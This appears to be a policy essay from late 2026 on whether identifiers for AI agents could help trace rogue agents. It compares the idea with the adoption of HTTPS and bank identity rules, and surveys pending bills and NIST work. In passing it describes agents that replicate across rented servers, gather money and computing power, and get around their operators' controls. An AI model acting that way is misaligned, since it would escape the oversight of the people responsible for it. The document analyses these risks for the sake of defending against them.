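Suppose agents running on an American company's model shut down another country's power grid. That country's government might assume that the US government ordered the attack and retaliate. If identifiers let investigators quickly trace the shutdown to a shipping company whose agents had malfunctioned, the two governments might avoid a war. States have many more ways to cause mass deaths than most agents do, so preventing retaliation could be a larger benefit of tracing than all the others.

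This reply is conjecture. It assumes that the attacked government would believe records held by an American company or registry. Foreign governments were already uneasy in July 2026 about Washington's apparent control over American models. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

A government that ordered an attack would have good reason to blame it on a runaway agent, and it could register the agent through an ordinary company in advance. An identifier shows who is responsible for the agent on paper, but that may not settle who gave the instruction. The government's denial would be more convincing if investigators from both the attacked country and its own could examine the agent's logs.

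An attacker who wanted two countries to fight could also use a stolen identifier to make one of them look guilty. If officials trusted identifiers more than they trust internet addresses today, framing a country might work better than it does now.

### Hours, weeks and months

Whether tracing could limit the damage depends partly on how fast the harm unfolds. Nobody knows how fast a future catastrophe would unfold, so the judgement below is based on how long people and institutions take to respond.

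If the harm takes hours, tracing will usually be too slow. OpenAI's staff needed about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July to begin stopping a test on their own computers. An emergency order would require a cabinet secretary to consult two other officials first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that participants in a closed workshop thought the available ways to record an agent's origin were "too brittle for fast-moving and hard-to-reverse actions". The exception would be a hosted agent that showed its identifier, if the victim's computers could send the identifier straight to the developer and the developer's computers would suspend the agent without waiting for a person. Developers would need safeguards against false reports, or anyone could use the system to shut down a competitor's agents.

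Tracing could help most with harms that unfold over weeks. Suppose a family of agents on rented servers doubles every three days. In the time it took to link the July agents to OpenAI, the family would grow eightfold. If officials learned of it only at the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, it would have grown 32-fold. California's proposal would cut the deadline to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. In 24 hours the family would grow by only about a quarter, so the hosts would have far fewer copies to shut down.

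When a harm takes months, the value of tracing depends largely on whether the harm still needs the agent. An agent slowly gathering money and computing power needs its accounts throughout, so investigators would have plenty of time to trace it if somebody noticed it. A virus that an agent helped design would spread without the agent. Tracing the agent might lead investigators to the laboratory in time to prevent a second release, but it would not slow the first.

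## Whether the system must be built before a catastrophe

Even where tracing would be fast enough to help, it works only if the agent already had an identifier and somebody had recorded it. Advocates of identification therefore argue that people must build the system before a catastrophe. Ball, who makes this argument in Hyperdimensional, thinks that very few people are working on even the basics and that a real loss of control is entirely possible if nobody acts.

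The claim about timing combines five narrower ones, and it is possible to accept some without the others:

1. Standards take years to write, and businesses take years more to adopt them. Chan and colleagues (2025) see adoption as a common obstacle for agent infrastructure, especially where several parties have to use the same kind.
2. Services can afford to refuse unidentified agents only once nearly all honest agents have identifiers. This follows from the arithmetic of refusal, in which most of the benefit comes from the last few per cent of participation.
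3. An investigator needs records that somebody began keeping before the incident. Participants in a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026 stressed the value of such records.
4. Software and habits that settle now will be hard to change. Chan and colleagues call this "lock-in".
5. Governments write worse rules during a crisis than before one. This is a common view of emergency laws, though people who write about agent identifiers mostly leave it unstated.

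Hadfield and colleagues would shorten the wait by beginning with standards that already exist.

### Twenty-two years to encrypt half the web

Chan and colleagues compare the infrastructure agents need with HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. HTTPS is now nearly universal, so its history gives some idea of how long adoption can take.

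Netscape, then the leading browser maker, created HTTPS in 1994 so that shoppers could send their card numbers safely. For most of the next twenty years, websites used it mainly for payments and logins. Site owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and renew it, and a newspaper or a hobbyist had little reason to do so. At the end of 2015, fewer than 40% of the pages loaded in Firefox came over HTTPS. The share passed half around the end of January 2017 and reached about 81% in February 2020.

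Several things increased the use of HTTPS. Some of the largest sites had already made it the default, including Gmail in 2010, Facebook in 2013 and Wikipedia in 2015. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013 gave others a reason to follow, and in 2014 Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. Let's Encrypt began offering the public free, automatically renewed certificates in December 2015. In January 2017 Google's Chrome started to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for a password or card number, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

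These causes overlap too much for anyone to say exactly how much each contributed. The general Chrome warning cannot have produced the majority, because it came about eighteen months after the majority was reached, although Google had announced its plans in 2016 and site owners had time to prepare. The warning probably did more to bring in late adopters. Free certificates removed the cost for small sites.

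Google's caution over browser warnings fits the claim about refusal. In 2018 it explained that it had held back a stronger, red warning for unencrypted pages because those pages had been too common. People learn to ignore a warning that appears on half the pages they visit. Similarly, a bank that refused half of all agents would lose customers to a bank that accepted them.

Twenty-two years is a poor forecast for agent identifiers, however, because for most of that time nobody was trying to encrypt the whole web. Once browser makers and a free certificate issuer pushed for encryption, the encrypted share doubled in a little over four years. A determined campaign for agent identifiers might take about as long. That would be too slow if dangerous self-sustaining agents appear in two years, but it would leave several years to spare if they appear in ten.

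The work would also be divided differently than it was for web certificates. The few big browsers could read certificates almost from the start, while millions of websites had to obtain them. With agents, a few AI companies could quickly attach identifiers to most of the agents they host, but every bank, shop and telephone company would need to be able to read them. Companies such as Cloudflare, which screen traffic for many websites, could do some of this for their customers. The American system for signing telephone calls suggests that a legal deadline would not be enough by itself.

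Chan and colleagues mention a less encouraging precedent. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange routes for internet traffic, but the original protocol cannot verify those routes. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube in the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Engineers have since developed a verifiable version, but network operators have been slow to adopt it.

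The difference may lie in who benefits. A website that adopted HTTPS protected its own visitors and escaped the warning label. A network that checks other networks' claims gains little until most of the others do the same. A cloud provider that checks agents' identifiers is more like the network, since it pays for the check but stopping a dangerous agent mostly benefits strangers. If so, voluntary adoption would be quick for shopping and slow for the checks that matter against rogue agents.

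### Websites wanted visitors

Browser warnings about missing certificates hurt websites because their owners wanted visitors. A rogue agent benefits from hiding what it is, so lacking an identifier does not hurt it unless somebody turns it away. Browsers could also detect a missing certificate immediately, whereas a service may mistake an agent without an identifier for a person.

A website's HTTPS certificate shows visitors which site they have reached, and they can remain anonymous. An agent identifier would instead tell the website who is visiting. HTTPS has let visitors present their own certificates since the 1990s, but public websites rarely ask for them, and they are used mainly inside companies and in some government services. Website certificates, which require nothing of visitors, became widespread, but agent identifiers are more like the visitor certificates that did not.

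Dishonest websites also adopted HTTPS as soon as free, automatic certificates made it easy. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, found that about 84% of phishing sites used HTTPS by the end of 2020. By then a missing certificate had become suspicious, but a valid one was almost no evidence that the site's owner was honest.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar case, TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites TRUSTe had certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. An agent that expects people to distrust it has more reason than an honest one to collect such credentials.

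The history of HTTPS therefore supports the claim that honest businesses need years and outside pressure to join an identification system, but it gives no reason to think that rogue agents would ever join one, except under false pretences.

### Records and entrances

The need for earlier records is the best supported of the five claims. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at the workshop in May noted that an AI system may respond differently to the same conditions. Investigators therefore often cannot reproduce an incident by running the system again, and the logs may be their only evidence.

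The participants also doubted that isolating one computer would contain a compromised agent, because the agent may have access to several connected services. They suggested revoking the agent's credentials and permissions instead, which can be done cleanly only if the agent had its own credentials before it was compromised.

This is a strong argument for keeping logs now and a weaker one for a public registry. A laboratory, bank or cloud provider can record which agent did what without telling outsiders, though a victim would then depend on that organization to search the records.

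Timing matters more for agent channels, the separate entrances for agents. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025, agents had difficulty using websites designed for people. Many would have chosen an entrance that was easier to use or allowed more requests, and the service could have asked for an identifier there. Chan and colleagues warned that agents might soon be able to use the ordinary entrance without difficulty, so encouraging them to use a separate one could be "time-sensitive".

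That opportunity has shrunk now that some agents, as Loosemore observes, work inside a person's own browser. A service could still attract agents to a separate entrance with faster responses and higher limits, but many agents can already use the entrance meant for people. This is the clearest case in which a few years of delay did harm, although rogue agents would never have chosen the separate entrance.

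### Are rules written in a crisis worse?

American banking is a test case, because regulators tried to introduce the same kind of rule before and after a crisis. In December 1998 federal bank regulators proposed that banks identify their customers and watch their accounts for unusual activity. More than 200,000 people sent in comments, nearly all of them hostile, and the regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one section required banks to verify the identity of anyone who opened an account. Banks had until October 2003 to comply.

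Advocates of building early can draw two arguments from this. Putting the rule into effect took about two years, even though Congress was in a hurry and banks already knew most of their customers. The hurry also produced some bad law. The government used another section of the Act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, and a federal appeals court found in 2015 that the Act had never authorised this.

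The same history suggests that a rule not written in a crisis may never be written. Careful officials proposed identity checks in a calm period, and the public rejected them. The public could reject agent identifiers too, given Ball's point that Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

Smaller incidents have not been enough so far to get the system built. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reported in September 2026 that Washington had been slow to respond to the summer's incidents and that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session. Meanwhile, American officials were urging other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

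Engineers could develop identifiers before any government requires them. They could settle the format, test it with volunteers and learn how it fails, so that a government that needed to act quickly could adopt something that already works. The dispute over who has to use it would be much harder to prepare for.

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer shows what happens without such preparation. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican co-sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, made a related point about states that had halted construction of AI infrastructure. According to IANS, he said such a moratorium does not produce an inventory of "the agents already on a hospital network". He is right that stopping new agents doesn't locate existing ones, though a pause could give people time to build a way to find them.

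### Reasons to hold back

An early standard might identify the wrong thing. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting a program act on somebody's account. Flanagan, writing about the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, reports that engineers have not been precise about whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

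Knowing which company's software is calling may be enough for a travel booking, but it would be nearly useless when one of a family of copies has turned criminal. Ball has not decided whether to identify individual instances or whole model families. If thousands of businesses adopted an identifier that showed only whose software was calling, they would have little commercial reason to replace it later.

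Careful design may reduce this risk, as it has for HTTPS. Engineers have replaced its encryption several times without rebuilding the web, because the browser and the website agree at the start of each connection which version to use. Old versions still lasted a long time, and browsers dropped one from 1999 only in 2020. An identifier format for agents could similarly leave room for both a system and an instance, as Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024, and for a record of ancestry, which nobody yet knows how to keep. Leaving room to change who may hold an identifier is harder. An identification system that admits only agents with a human principal could not easily include Ball's ownerless agents.

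A second worry is that a system designed for commerce would not expand beyond it. Businesses would pay for the parts that settle disputes and prevent fraud, but they would have no reason to pay for a blacklist of ownerless agents or for checks at obscure hosting companies abroad. However, some of the banks and cloud providers using the commercial system would also be gatekeepers in an emergency, and they could tighten an existing check much faster than they could introduce a new one. The commercial system would therefore help those companies prepare, but it would not help where a rogue agent hijacks a household device.

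Early mandates could also entrench whoever is already powerful. A government could use a registry for surveillance, and the loss of privacy grows with the size of the scheme. Large firms might benefit too. Chan and colleagues note that one company's ID system could fail to recognise another's, which would make identifiers less useful but shut out competitors. They compare this to a restaurant that cannot move its reviews from Yelp to Google. Google, together with a number of large companies, has introduced its own protocol for communication between agents, and smaller developers may be unable to compete even with a better design.

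GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and Infoblox, which sells services for managing them, already support the Stop Rogue AI Act. Infoblox told Josh Gottheimer's office that it was especially encouraged by the bill's preference for open standards built on infrastructure such as the domain name system. The design may well be sound, and an open standard is better than a proprietary one, but Infoblox stands to gain from it.

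The hardest objection is that time safety engineers and legislators spend on identifiers leaves them less time to work on containing agents. Chan and colleagues concede part of this. They suggest that organisations with very limited resources might concentrate on tools that work without wide adoption, such as those for undoing an agent's actions. They take no position on which should come first.

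Better isolation of one package server would have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whereas identifiers would at best have shortened its aftermath. An AI company that has to choose should therefore secure its test environments before joining a registry.

But containment works only if whoever runs a model contains it. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, people will be able to download models with roughly the same abilities about a year after a company first has to contain them. Containment would then give only about a year to prepare for each new level of ability, so an identification system that takes four years to spread would have to be started well before the models that justify it exist.

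Work on containment also competes little with work on identifiers, because containment occupies security staff at a few laboratories, while identifiers occupy standards engineers, banks and telephone companies. The two compete mainly for the attention of legislators, who pass few AI laws of any sort. Bengio and colleagues argue for using several safeguards in layers, since each has flaws.

### What was under construction in December 2026

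Most of the work under way at the time concerned ordinary accountability. The table gives the stage each effort had reached and an assessment of how useful it would be against rogue agents.

| Work | Stage in early December 2026 | What it covers | Use against a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Not law; standards due a year after enactment | Agents on an organisation's own network | Could reveal one hiding inside such a network |
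| NIST's identity project | Ten principles published; demonstrations and a guide to come | Agents that businesses and consumers use | Separate, revocable credentials and reliable logs |
| ITU focus group | Began in July | Trust and identity for people and agents | Possibly, common methods across borders |
| IETF discussions | Still debating what to identify | Software that acts for somebody else | Might help follow chains of sub-agents |
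| Federal incident practices | Published; voluntary | Agents that break limits in training and tests | Containment and reporting, without public identifiers |

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in September, is fairly modest in scope despite its alarming name. NIST would write mostly voluntary standards for keeping a continuous inventory of the agents on an organisation's systems, checking who built and runs each one without relying on "just a vendor's word", and cutting off access. Axios reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

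An inventory limited to one organisation's network is easier to complete than one covering the open internet, which has no owner who could require every program to be listed. A hospital could require this on its own network and achieve nearly complete coverage, so that an unlisted agent would stand out. But the hospital would learn nothing from the inventory about an agent attacking from outside the network.

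Like the Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Even if the new Congress passed it within weeks, the standards would not be due until early 2028. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates, which may help the bill pass.

NIST has begun work on agent identity without waiting for the bill. In August, Fisher (2026) opened a series of posts on the subject with *Back to the Future*. Booth (2026) followed in October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The principles grew partly out of more than 600 responses to a paper the agency published in February, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an organisation should give each agent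 its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter.

These principles address several things that went wrong at OpenAI, including shared credentials and false records. They offer much less guidance on agents that nobody launched or that their launchers no longer control. The project, whose title begins with "Accelerating the Adoption", is meant to help businesses use agents safely. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The principles came eight months after the paper, and the practical guide had not yet been published.

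The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) started its focus group on trust and identity with the backing of 54 governments. Such broad support could matter for agents that move between countries, because digital credentials for people still work poorly across borders. The IETF meeting included a preliminary session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority. Flanagan's reasons for identifying agents are liability, better service, security and commercial interest. Agents without owners could fall under security, but she does not discuss them.

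Officials concerned about rogue agents or mass harm have mostly chosen tools other than identification. NIST and two security agencies, for example, published ten voluntary practices for cases where agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They call for developers to confirm that containment works before letting agents resume.

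Gottheimer and Lawler made a similar choice in their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A September call for control of the most advanced models, signed by twenty-two leaders but not by the United States or China, likewise asked for testing, independent evaluators and shared incident reports.

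The World Bank has advised governments not to wait for standards to mature, according to Biometric Update. But none of the efforts in the table would require a cloud provider to ask for an agent's identifier before renting out computing power, or a bank to ask for one before moving the agent's money.
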